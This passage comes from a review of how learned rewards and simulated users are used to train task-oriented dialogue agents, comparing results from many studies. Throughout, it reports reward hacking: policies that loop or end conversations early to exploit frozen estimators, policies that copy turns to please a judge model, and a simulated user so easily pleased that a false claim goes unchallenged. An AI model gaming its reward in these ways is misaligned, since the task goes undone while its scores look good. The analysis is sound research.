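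A simulator that carried on after *no-offer* would help separate the explanations. A policy that had collapsed onto the act would probably keep using it, while one that used it to end the conversation would no longer benefit from it. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for reward learning, isolates the incentive to end early in a similar way. An agent can move back and forth between two states or leave for good. Each step earns a point in one version of the task and loses a point in the other, so a method biased towards ending early does badly on the first and well on the second.

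### A frozen reward with a penalty for repeats

Shimoyama and colleagues proposed going back to a frozen estimator and dealing with loops separately. Their estimator learns how probable each state–act pair is in the human dialogues. Calculating this directly would require summing over about $2^{700}$ possible pairs, so they used noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a network to distinguish each human pair from ten randomly drawn ones. Because the probability of drawing each random pair is known, the network's score $f_w(s,a)$ can be used as the logarithm of the pair's probability in the human data, $\log p_w(s,a)$.

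The reward is then

$$\hat r(s,a)=\begin{cases}-30{,}000 & \text{if the pair repeats in a loop}\\ \log p_w(s,a)-f_{\min}-\log\pi(a\mid s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $f_{\min}$ is the lowest score, which the researchers estimated from 1,000 random pairs. Log-probabilities are negative, and a negative reward on every turn would push the policy to cut conversations short. Subtracting $f_{\min}$ makes the reward for ordinary turns positive, but this brings back the incentive to loop, which the penalty is meant to cancel.

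The policy trained on this reward had few loop dialogues and no dialogues that ended on *no-offer*, and its success rate was higher than GDPL's. The researchers credit the absence of *no-offer* endings to the removal of adversarial training. The policy trained with the plain frozen estimator had no such endings either, but both frozen rewards are also positive, so a policy would have lost reward by ending a dialogue early. The experiment therefore can't show whether the improvement came from dropping adversarial training or from making the rewards positive.

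All these tests used the agenda simulator, so they don't show how the new policy would behave with a different user. The penalty also works only because the researchers had already seen the loops and could define them exactly. A policy could avoid the penalty by adding a different unnecessary act to each repeated offer, which would change the pair every time without getting any closer to a booking.

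Li, Lee and colleagues also froze their estimator, but trained it on harder negative examples than random state-act pairs, most of which are nonsense and easy to reject. Their negatives came partly from a generator trained to produce convincing pairs, and partly from human states matched with the wrong act. The estimator's reward was $\log D$, which is never positive, so it didn't reward extra turns. They added the hand-written reward, which gave the policy a reason to finish the task rather than just end the conversation. With a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the combined reward led to faster learning and a higher success rate than the hand-written reward alone, but it still requires the user's true goal.

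Allowing both positive and negative rewards works in some environments but not others. Jena and colleagues' agents succeeded at least 91% of the time in five grid worlds, including ones where opening the wrong door or touching lava ended the episode. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) tested the same form of reward on six simulated robot tasks. It scored about zero on three of them, where the always-positive reward matched the expert. An always-positive reward acts as a bonus for surviving, which helps a walking robot because its episode ends when it falls, but a booking system has to finish the conversation, and only once the guest has a room.

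### Frozen and updated rewards for language models

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play the user, rather than the assistant, in chat conversations. Part of its reward came from a classifier trained to tell its messages from those of real users. When they froze the classifier, the model maximised this part of the reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. They compared this with a classifier retrained every 25 steps on a mixture of recent and older conversations.

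The first column of results below gives the percentage of conversations that at least one of three detectors classified as human. For the second column, a stricter test, the researchers trained a new detector for each finished simulator. The column gives the average probability of being human that this detector assigned to the simulator's conversations.

| Training of the simulated user | Passed as human (%) | Stricter test (%) |
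|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real users only | 68.2 | 25.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without the naturalness reward | 42.0 | 6.6 |
| With a frozen classifier | 11.3 | 0.8 |
| With a regularly retrained classifier | 71.8 | 9.4 |

The frozen reward was worse than having no reward for naturalness. Retraining the classifier restored the pass rate, but a new detector could still recognise the simulator more easily than before reinforcement learning. Gul and colleagues also kept hand-written reward terms for repetition and for ending the conversation at the wrong time. The whole reward became zero if the simulator repeated one of its earlier messages word for word, and the simulator received a small bonus or penalty depending on whether it had conveyed everything it was supposed to before ending the conversation.

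Language models trained on another model's judgement can also start repeating themselves. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports policies that copied recent turns verbatim to score well with a small judge model. Filters and a length-based reward prevented some of the simpler exploits but led to others.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested whether correcting known failures is enough. They had trained a counselling policy on a reward model built from psychologists' preferences, and had a list of the behaviours the policy exploited. They added about 15,000 response pairs showing these behaviours to the original 30,000 training examples, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy on it. The new policy's score on a separate counselling benchmark rose and then fell, as the first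 policy's had, and most of its exploits were new.

Their alternative keeps the reward model fixed and changes the penalties during training. Every five steps, a second language model reads a sample of the policy's replies and can write a penalty for a behaviour that the reward model seems to encourage. Late in training, a policy trained this way averaged 3.84 on the benchmark, compared with 3.39 for one trained on the reward model alone. The method can't prevent a failure from first appearing, because the second model writes a penalty only after the behaviour has appeared in several of the policy's replies.

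## Policies trained with one simulated user and tested with others

Most of the policies in the last two sections were trained and tested with the same simulated user. If such a policy succeeds often, it may have learned the task, or it may only have learned how that simulator behaves. In 2005, Jost Schatzmann and colleagues proposed cross-model evaluation to distinguish the two. A developer with $N$ simulators trains one policy with each, then tests every policy with every simulator, as Hou, Fang and colleagues explain in *A Corpus-free State2Seq User Simulator for Task-oriented Dialogue* (2019). A policy trained with a good simulator should still do well with a poor one, so the best simulator for training is the one whose policy has the highest average performance across all the simulators. Few developers used the test. *A Generative User Simulator with GPT-based Architecture and Goal State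 Tracking* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2022) lists ten earlier simulators, and the developers of only three had run it.

A drop in success with a new simulator can have two causes. Let $S_{A\to B}$ be the success rate of a policy trained with simulator $A$ and tested with simulator $B$. Then

$$S_{A\to A}-S_{A\to B}=\underbrace{(S_{A\to A}-S_{B\to B})}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{(S_{B\to B}-S_{A\to B})}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

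If simulator $B$ plays a customer who won't give dates, every policy will do worse with $B$, even one trained with it. That part of the drop is due to difficulty. The part due to mismatch is what the policy loses by training with simulator $A$ instead of $B$, and only this part counts against $A$ as a training simulator.

### Six simulators and one restaurant task

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, trained policies with one simulator and tested them with others, using six simulators in all on MultiWOZ's restaurant task. The simulated user has to find a restaurant that meets its constraints and then either ask for details or book a table.

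Three of the simulators were agenda-based and differed only in how they worded the user's messages. One filled in hand-written templates, one retrieved sentences that MultiWOZ users had typed in similar situations, and one generated sentences with a neural network. The other three were trained on the recordings, by supervised learning, to make the user's decisions. One of these used templates, one used retrieval, and one used a single network for everything from understanding the system's reply to wording the next message.

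All six policies had the same design and trained on the same hand-written reward, which was +1 for success, −1 for failure and −0.1 for each extra turn. Shi and colleagues ran 200 dialogues for each pairing of policy and simulator. They also had 100 crowd workers talk to each system and report whether it had solved their problem. An answer of "partially" counted as half a success. In the table, each row is a policy and each column is the user it was tested with.

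| Trained with | Agenda, templates | Agenda, retrieval | Agenda, generation | Supervised, templates | Supervised, retrieval | Supervised, end-to-end | Average | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 0.975 | 0.540 | 0.725 | 0.985 | 0.925 | 0.770 | 0.820 | 0.814 |
| Agenda, retrieval | 0.960 | 0.900 | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.975 | 0.820 | 0.935 | 0.906 |
| Agenda, generation | 0.790 | 0.785 | 0.950 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.815 | 0.882 | 0.904 |
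| Supervised, templates | 0.305 | 0.230 | 0.355 | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.840 | 0.616 | 0.781 |
| Supervised, retrieval | 0.300 | 0.230 | 0.300 | 0.965 | 0.935 | 0.705 | 0.573 | 0.823 |
| Supervised, end-to-end | 0.200 | 0.235 | 0.200 | 0.730 | 0.630 | 0.770 | 0.461 | 0.607 |

The policy trained with the supervised template simulator succeeded in 99% of its dialogues with that simulator, but in only 30.5% with the agenda template simulator. The agenda template simulator isn't much harder, since the policy trained with it reached 97.5%. Difficulty therefore explains 1.5 points of the 68.5-point drop, and the mismatch between the training and test simulators explains the other 67.

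An error in a learned reward can't have caused this, because all six policies used the same hand-written reward, based on whether the task actually succeeded. That makes the experiment a useful control for studies of learned rewards. GDPL's success rate fell by 67 points between its two simulators, and Shi and colleagues' result shows that a change of simulator can cause a drop that large without any fault in the reward.

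Shi and colleagues traced the failure to the simulated users' behavior. The agenda simulators had an explicit rule for asking whether anything else was on offer. The supervised simulators had no such rule and mostly followed the most common paths in the recordings, so policies trained with them got little practice with that question. Success fell very little in the other direction, and all three agenda-trained policies succeeded at least 92.5% of the time with the supervised template and retrieval simulators.

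### Why varied wording helped

The agenda template and agenda retrieval simulators follow the same rules and differ only in their sentences. The policy trained on templates scored 0.975 with its own simulator but 0.540 with the retrieval simulator, whose sentences come from real users. The policy trained on retrieved sentences scored 0.900 with its own simulator and 0.960 with the template simulator.

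The policy's input helps explain this. It included the state tracker's record and a count of each word in the user's latest message. The template simulator had a vocabulary of 180 words, and the retrieval simulator had one of 383. A policy trained only on templates can learn to respond to words that happen to appear in the template for, say, booking a table. Those words are a spurious feature, because a real user can ask for a table without them. When the same request is worded in many ways, the policy does better by relying on what the wordings have in common.

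But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. The agenda generation simulator had the smallest vocabulary, at 159 words, and its sentences were among the least fluent. People still gave the policy trained with it a solved ratio of 0.904, almost the same as the retrieval policy's. Perhaps a policy trained on many clumsy sentences learns not to depend on exact wording, but Shi and colleagues didn't test this.

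Varied wording also doesn't make up for missing behaviour. Human raters gave the supervised retrieval simulator the highest score for language diversity, 4.3, but the policy trained with it never got above 30% when tested with any agenda simulator.

### How well the cross-test predicted people's verdicts

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, a policy's success with its training simulator was almost unrelated to its success with people. Across the six policies, the rank correlation between success with the training simulator and the crowd workers' solved ratio was −0.09. The correlation was 0.83 when success was averaged over all six simulators. Six policies are too few for a precise estimate, but the policy that people rated highest ranked fifth by success with its own simulator and first by average success.

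The cross-test predicted the size of a failure much less reliably. The supervised template policy scored between 0.230 and 0.355 with the agenda simulators and 0.781 with people. Part of this difference comes from the credit for partly solved problems. Another likely reason is that the agenda simulators asked for "anything else" more often than people do, so one missing skill spoiled far more of their dialogues.

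Reading the simulators' conversations would not have shown which one trained the best policy. Ten volunteers read sample dialogues and rated the simulators. They gave the supervised template simulator the highest overall score, 4.74, and the agenda retrieval simulator 3.74. But the policy trained with the agenda retrieval simulator scored 0.906, compared with 0.781 for the one trained with the supervised template simulator. A simulated user can be pleasant to read because it is fluent and predictable, but a predictable user gives the policy less to learn from.

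Hou and colleagues found a similar pattern in movie booking. They used templates and a partly trained agent to generate varied dialogues, then trained a neural simulator on them. Averaged over training, a policy trained with a standard agenda simulator succeeded 81.4% of the time with that simulator, and a policy trained with the new simulator succeeded 80.0% of the time with its own. When the simulators were swapped, the agenda-trained policy averaged 43.8% and the other policy 55.1%. In a small trial with two domain experts playing the user, the policies succeeded 57.1% and 77.8% of the time, respectively. Two simpler neural simulators produced policies slightly worse than the agenda simulator's. Hou and colleagues blame inaccurate replies, which suggests that variety helps only if the simulated user still makes sense.

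A later cross-test shows why the difficulty of a test simulator has to be separated from its mismatch with the training simulator. *ConvLab-3* (Zhu, Geishauser and colleagues, 2022) compared an agenda-based simulator, ABUS, with two transformer-based ones: TUS, which produces dialogue acts, and GenTUS, which produces both acts and sentences. The figures are success rates.

| Tested with | Trained with ABUS | Trained with TUS | Trained with GenTUS |
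|---|---|---|---|
| ABUS | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| TUS | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| GenTUS | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The ABUS-trained policy scores 37 points lower when tested with GenTUS than with ABUS. Most of that drop comes from GenTUS being a harder test user. Even a policy trained with GenTUS reaches only 0.63 with it, so difficulty accounts for 30 of the points and the mismatch between training and test simulators for 7. Training with GenTUS, the most demanding simulator, gives the best results with both transformer simulators, GenTUS and TUS. The GenTUS-trained policy beats the TUS-trained one by 7 points when tested with TUS, and scores only 4 points lower than the ABUS-trained one when tested with ABUS, the agenda simulator.

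### Language models as users

Developers now usually simulate a user by prompting a chat assistant to play a customer with a goal, such as returning an order. This requires no rules or additional training data, and the model's sentences are fluent and varied. But the model has learned to act as a helpful assistant, and customers don't behave that way.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, UserLM-8b, on 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations to produce the user's messages instead of the assistant's. The model receives a one-line summary of what the user wants and also learns when to end the conversation. They compared it with GPT-4o playing a user and, where they could, measured real users' messages too.

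| Measure (%) | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Average probability of human authorship, from a detector | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Stayed in the role of user | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Refused to be diverted from its goal | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |
| Ended the conversation when the real user did (F1) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |

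In the test of whether a model stays in the user's role, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked for the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it usually started answering its own question. It also almost never ended a conversation at the right point.

Naous and colleagues had a GPT-4o assistant solve 65 mathematics and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o simulated the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower score more realistic, but nobody measured how the assistant did with people on these tasks, and a simulator can lower scores by behaving in ways real users don't. UserLM-8b revealed less of the required information than the GPT simulators did, and in 43.8% of its conversations it added demands that weren't in the original task.

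### Comparisons with real customers

Two studies in 2026 replaced the user simulator with people. Both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service requests. The agent succeeds at a task if it leaves the database in exactly the right state and gives the customer any information they asked for.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. The researchers compared them with 31 language-model simulators, using the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with the general-purpose simulators, most of which made its job easier. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns and were polite in 15%, while GPT-4o wrote short messages in 1% and was polite in 49%. The simulators also tended to give all their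 details at once, and when something went wrong they politely tried another approach where a person might complain.

Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into a score out of 100 for similarity to people. A second group of people scored 92.7 and the best simulator scored 76.0. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 and GPT-4o scored 71.2, which reverses the ranking of Naous and colleagues. The change of domain probably explains this, because UserLM-8b learned from open-ended human chats with a one-line goal, whereas a τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions about orders, dates and conditions. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. The agent succeeded less often with all four specialised simulators in the study than with people, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' poor instruction-following, not their realism.

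In a small trial, the researchers used their findings to write a prompt telling the simulator to act more like a person. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, examined which users the simulator resembles. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent was always GPT-4o. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that played the customer raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

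On the 18 selected tasks, the average success rate was 50% with the simulator, by design, and 45.2% with American participants. The differences were larger at individual difficulty levels. Tasks that always failed with the simulator succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and tasks that succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator dropped to 39.0%. Some of this is due to how the researchers chose the tasks. They set the difficulty levels from five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 30% will fail all five about one time in six.

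Comparisons between groups of people don't have this problem, since all groups drew from the same tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The simulator's results differed from those of African American Vernacular English speakers by an average of 20.3 points per difficulty level, compared with 11.7 for Standard American English speakers. A policy trained only with this simulator is likely to make more mistakes with some customers than with others.

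Conversations with simulated users and with people also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. With people, the usual cause was something the customer had misunderstood, left out or done only in part. A policy trained with the simulator would get less practice at recovering from such mistakes.

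Newer models still seem to make the task too easy when they play the customer, though it is hard to tell by how much. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, as the agent, has success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% on τ-bench with three recent frontier models as the customer, compared with 63.6% with human customers. Zhou and colleagues obtained exactly the same human figure with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If the figure comes from their earlier study, part of the gap reflects a better agent rather than an easier customer.

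### Training with a language model as the user

All these comparisons tested finished agents. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) studied how the choice of simulator affects training. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. Two separate language models judged each conversation and supplied the reward.

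Three of the simulated users were versions of an assistant prompted to play a role. The first received only an instruction and a goal. The second began each conversation with a real user's opening message, and the third also received a random personality trait, such as impatience. The fourth was the same underlying model fine-tuned on real users' messages, much like UserLM-8b. The researchers used a fifth, trained on later conversations with other assistants, only for testing. The first three columns of results give the judges' scores out of 100.

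| Assistant trained with | Tested with basic role-play | Tested with fine-tuned user | Tested with held-out fine-tuned user | People preferred it to the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator (original) | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 | – |
| Basic role-play | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 50.6 |
| Role-play with real openings | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 | – |
| Role-play with personalities | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 | – |
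| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 58.1 |

When tested with the basic role-play user, all four trained assistants looked equally good. When tested with the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained on basic role-play scored 9.6 points lower than the one trained on the fine-tuned user. The gap between the two also widened as conversations went on. Suh and colleagues had 283 people write texts with pairs of assistants and choose the better reply at each turn. These people showed no detectable preference between the assistant trained with basic role-play and the original. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the original 58.1% of the time and to the role-play version 57.3% of the time.

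Suh and colleagues attribute the failure of role-play training to the shift from simulated to real users. Their results suggest that the judges were also at fault. The assistant trained on basic role-play scored about 12 points higher than the original with both fine-tuned simulated users, neither of which was used in its training. If the simulator were the only problem, people should have noticed a gain that held up with two new simulated users, but they were evenly split. The user study covered only writing tasks, which may account for some of the discrepancy. The rest would be because the assistant had learned to do things that the judges rewarded but people didn't care about.

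Using a larger role-playing model as the simulated user did not significantly improve the assistant trained with it, but using a larger fine-tuned model did. On a benchmark drawn from real conversations, an assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulated user of 32 billion parameters beat one trained with a 14-billion-parameter version 56.8% of the time.

Phan and colleagues obtained a similar result for agents. They trained a simulator on human conversations and on users' accounts of what they had been thinking, then rewarded it for 13 awkward behaviours, such as changing its requirements or not answering a request for clarification. They froze this simulator and used it to train one agent, then trained a second agent with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user. Across eight environments and nine other simulated users, the first agent averaged 29.5 and the second averaged 26.1. The first agent scored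 higher with all nine users, including GPT-5.6, which is closely related to GPT-5.5. Phan and colleagues didn't test either agent with people.

### When the simulated user also gives the reward

A developer can save the cost of a separate judge by having the simulated user rate the conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains each simulator to write the user's messages and evaluate the assistant at every turn.

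When one simulator both plays the user and scores the dialogue, the same weakness can affect both roles. Suppose the policy tells a hotel guest, without checking, that a room comes with parking. A simulated guest that tends to agree with the assistant will thank it, book the room and give it full marks, so no complaint exposes the error and no low score discourages it. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that the policy can then learn to win the simulator's approval instead of completing the task. If a separate judge or a database check provided the score, the policy would have to get the false claim past both the simulated guest and that check.

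Zhou and colleagues measured how far a language model's ratings of an agent differ from those of people who have interacted with it. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much too highly for human-likeness and for willingness to use it again, and slightly too low for completing the task. Its overall rating was too high by 18% of the scale. Only differences between scores matter in training, so these high ratings do harm only if the model overrates some replies more than others, which can't be determined from an average error.

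People often disagreed with τ-bench's fixed rule for judging whether a conversation succeeded. They judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the rule leaves out much of what matters to users. But the participants couldn't see the database either, so some of them may have been satisfied with an agent that had changed the wrong order.

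Phan and colleagues used the simulator's opinions in a more limited way, and their agent's reward came from the task itself. A separate model turned the simulated user's private thoughts and next message into short coaching notes, and training gave extra weight to the words in the agent's reply that the notes made more likely. This raised the average from 29.5 to 31.1, again with improvements for all nine test users. A simulated user that is too easily pleased can therefore distort the coaching, but it can't make a failed task count as a success.

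### Training with several kinds of user

The evidence that training with several simulated users makes up for the gaps in one is weaker than the cross-tests might suggest. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant with random personalities, which gave it many kinds of user to practise with, and another with real opening messages. On the benchmark of real conversations, the first assistant beat the second 51.0% of the time, which is within the margin of error of 50%.

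Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, tested mixtures more directly. They kept one simulator and replaced some of its sentences with the word "inaudible" before the agent saw them. Each sentence had a 0%, 20% or 40% chance of being replaced. The simulator received no information about which sentences were replaced. One training schedule alternated the three levels, and another raised the replacement rate gradually. The table shows success rates for a 4-billion-parameter agent when 40% of sentences were replaced. τ²-bench is a successor to τ-bench, and ToolWOZ consists of booking tasks like those in MultiWOZ.

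| Users in training | τ²-bench (%) | ToolWOZ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing lost | 41.2 | 74.6 |
| 40% lost | 39.2 | 74.8 |
| Three levels alternating | 41.7 | 77.8 |
| Losses growing gradually | 36.5 | 75.4 |

Three runs of a single configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points, so none of the apparent gains is reliable. A smaller agent did worse on ToolWOZ with both mixtures, losing 9 to 11 points with users who sent complete messages. Almost all of the performance lost with unclear users is due to difficulty, as defined earlier. Mismatch is −2.0 points on τ²-bench and 0.2 on ToolWOZ, so training with such users could recover almost nothing.

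The agent lacked something different here than in the restaurant experiment. A request in unfamiliar words still contains the information the policy needs, and practice with varied wording teaches the policy to find it. When a sentence is lost, that information is missing, so the agent has to notice the gap and ask at the right moment. Bao and colleagues found that telling the agent to ask more often hardly changed its success.

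The training algorithm may also have limited performance. The standard version gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a well-timed question in a failed booking counts as a mistake. Bao and colleagues had the agent write a private note before each action, recording what the task needed and what was still missing. They then compared turns from different conversations that had reached the same situation. An agent trained this way with 40% of sentences lost succeeded 81.5% of the time on ToolWOZ under the same conditions, compared with 74.8% for the standard algorithm. With nothing lost, the rates were 87.1% and 85.9%. Another method that started from the same warm-up examples reached only 59.1% with the unclear users, so the warm-up doesn't explain the improvement.

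Alternating between levels of lost speech is not the same as training with users that behave differently. None of these studies trained one policy with several independently built simulators and then tested it with people. Such a study would need repeated runs and more than one stopping point. In an exploratory test, Bao and colleagues trained policies with a smaller and a larger language model as the user. After four passes through the data, each policy did better with its own simulator, but after eight the order had reversed.

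## Satisfaction and success estimators carried to new domains

Most of the experiments in the last section changed the user but not the task. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues changed the task in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (2017). They trained a satisfaction estimator on phone calls about bus times in Pittsburgh, froze it, and used it as the reward to train policies that help people find restaurants, hotels and laptops. With perfect speech recognition, these policies mostly succeeded about as often as policies trained on the true success signal.

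### Scoring the conversation instead of the task

The estimator predicts interaction quality, a rating from 1 (extremely unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied). Its training data came from 200 calls to Let's Go, a bus information system with real callers. Three experts rated each call after every exchange (4,885 in total), and the median of their ratings was the label. Ultes and colleagues used experts because callers' own ratings vary so much.

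The estimator has 16 inputs. Five describe the latest exchange: whether the speech recogniser got a result, its confidence score, whether the system repeated its previous question, whether it asked a question or made a statement, and whether it asked for confirmation. The other 11 are mostly counts and averages of these over the last three exchanges or the whole call. No input records what the caller wanted or what the system told the caller.

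The estimate is $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi(x)$ is these 16 numbers for a conversation $x$ and $g$ is the fitted function. Moving from buses to hotels changes nearly everything about $x$ but much less about $\phi(x)$, and answering the same question three times annoys users in either domain. The features still shift somewhat, since Let's Go calls averaged 24 exchanges, compared with four to nine in the new domains. Rating every exchange probably helped, because the estimator also learned from the openings of long calls.

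For a conversation of $T$ turns with a final estimated quality of $q$, the policy receives

$$R_{\text{IQ}}=5(q-1)-T$$

The hand-written reward used for comparison was the usual 20 points for success minus $T$. In one published conversation, a policy trained on the hand-written reward greets the caller twice, asks about the price range three times in a row and then finds a restaurant on turn 7. The hand-written reward is 13, but the estimated quality is 1, so the quality reward is −7. In another, a policy trained on the quality reward finds a restaurant in six turns with an estimated quality of 4. The hand-written reward is 14 and the quality reward is 9.

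That second conversation also shows a gap in the features. The system asks the caller to confirm that they want international food, asks about price, and then asks for the same confirmation again. The repetition feature misses the repeat because it compares each question only with the one just before it. Still, a policy is unlikely to gain reward from longer loops. Unlike the frozen estimator that led a policy to repeat itself, this one gives its reward only once, at the end, and each extra turn subtracts a point.

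### Results in the new domains

Ultes and colleagues trained each policy on 1,000 conversations with an agenda-based simulator, tested it on 100, and repeated the whole process three times. The simulator could corrupt the user's dialogue acts to imitate speech recognition errors. The table gives success rates in percent.

| New domain | No errors: success reward | No errors: quality reward | 30% errors: success reward | 30% errors: quality reward |
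|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 98 | 98 | 84 | 76 |
| Cambridge hotels | 97 | 96 | 62 | 55 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 93 | 93 | 46 | 41 |
| San Francisco hotels | 94 | 93 | 51 | 50 |
| Laptops | 85 | 89 | 45 | 41 |
| Televisions | 92 | 86 | 69 | 68 |

With 30% errors, the quality reward did worse in all six domains, by 4 points on average, but the difference was statistically significant only for Cambridge restaurants. Ultes and colleagues suggest that noise makes even successful callers unhappy, so satisfaction distinguishes success from failure less clearly. They also say that results are worse when the new domain is less like the old one. The table supports this only weakly, since the quality reward did better on laptops, which have little in common with buses, when there were no errors.

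Estimated quality was higher with the quality reward in all 18 combinations of domain and error rate. This is weak evidence that users would be happier, because the same estimator provided both the reward and the test score, so a policy that exploited the estimator would also score higher.

The better evidence comes from a test with people, in which Ultes and colleagues had paid callers talk to the Cambridge restaurant system while it was learning, with two policies for each reward. The quality reward led to the same success rate as the success reward and slightly higher ratings from callers. A third reward, based directly on callers' ratings, led to slightly higher satisfaction still. The restaurant domain was the only one they tested with people, and it had the fewest search constraints (three).

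Nobody measured how accurate the estimator was in the new domains, which would have required new expert ratings. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) measured this for a different estimator that also used domain-independent features. That estimator's predictions correlated with the ratings at about 0.79 in 26 familiar domains and about 0.67 in a new one. So restricting an estimator to domain-independent features may reduce the loss of accuracy in a new domain, but it doesn't eliminate it.

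### A more accurate estimator that was less robust

The 2017 estimator was a support vector machine that relied on the 11 hand-made summaries to represent the course of the call. *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (Ultes, 2019) replaced it with a bidirectional LSTM, a neural network that processes the conversation so far both forwards and backwards. It takes only the five facts about each exchange as input. An attention layer then weights the exchanges by their relevance to the current rating. The network can therefore learn, for example, whether two failed recognitions in a row matter more than two far apart.

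Ultes also found that the usual accuracy test was flawed because researchers had divided the data by exchange. Parts of the same call could appear in both the training and test sets, so a network could do well by memorising calls. The table compares this split with one that keeps each call whole. Average recall is the share of exchanges rated correctly, calculated for each of the five ratings and then averaged. Random guessing would score 0.20, and human raters score 0.69.

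| Estimator | Average recall, split by exchange | Average recall, split by call | Within one point, split by call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| BiLSTM with attention | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.94 |

The new estimator was still clearly better on bus calls. In the five domains other than televisions, policies trained with it as the reward had average success rates of 98% without recognition errors and 82% with 30% errors. The rates were 98% and 81% with the old estimator, and 98% and 83% with the true success signal. These experiments used only simulated users. Ultes scored each policy with the estimator used to train it, so a policy that exploited its own estimator would again have scored well. Scoring the policies with each other's estimators would have been an easy partial check.

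Ultes concluded that the learned timing patterns weren't too specific to bus calls. But two years later, in *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction*, Ultes and Maier (2021) went back to the support vector machine because the BiLSTM's performance "degrades drastically" when users behave less like the callers in the training data. They don't give figures, but if they are right, the BiLSTM was the worse choice for unfamiliar users, even though it was more accurate on held-out bus calls.

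The older estimator also performed poorly with such users. Ultes and Maier trained policies for Cambridge restaurants with a less cooperative simulated user and a 15% recognition error rate. Policies rewarded only for success succeeded 90% of the time, while those rewarded only for estimated quality succeeded 78% of the time. In the 2017 experiment, which used the same domain and error rate but more cooperative users, the gap was one percentage point.

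To fix this, they combined the two rewards and gave nothing for quality unless the task succeeded. With 60% of the weight on success, the resulting policy succeeded 88% of the time and had an estimated quality of 2.5, compared with 2.0 when trained on success alone. The small loss in success may be chance, since two nominally identical versions of the success-only reward gave 90% and 87%. But the combined reward requires knowing whether the task succeeded, which the quality estimator was meant to make unnecessary.

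Giving more weight to quality also made the policies ask for confirmation more often. Ultes and Maier take this as a sign that users are more satisfied when the system checks what they have said. The increase could also be reward hacking, because whether the system asked for confirmation is one of the estimator's inputs, and no real users rated these conversations.

### An estimator that uses the words

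Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, also trained an estimator of interaction quality on Let's Go, this time on 400 calls, but used the words of the conversation as input instead of the speech recogniser's statistics. On bus calls, it was slightly better than the BiLSTM, with an average recall of 0.55. In a version of the bus task with six constraints, policies trained with the estimator as the reward succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 81% for policies trained on the true success signal.

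Policies trained with the same estimator for Cambridge restaurants succeeded only 44% of the time, with large differences between runs, compared with 99% for policies trained with the true success signal. The feature-based estimators had reached 98% to 99% in that domain when there were no recognition errors, which is good evidence that restricting the inputs made the transfer possible.

The new subject seems to have made the estimator's scores misleading. Unfamiliar wording alone probably didn't cause the failure, because the estimator, which had learned from real callers, still worked well for buses when Rojas-Barahona's simulated users spoke in templates.

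### A pleasant conversation and the wrong hotel

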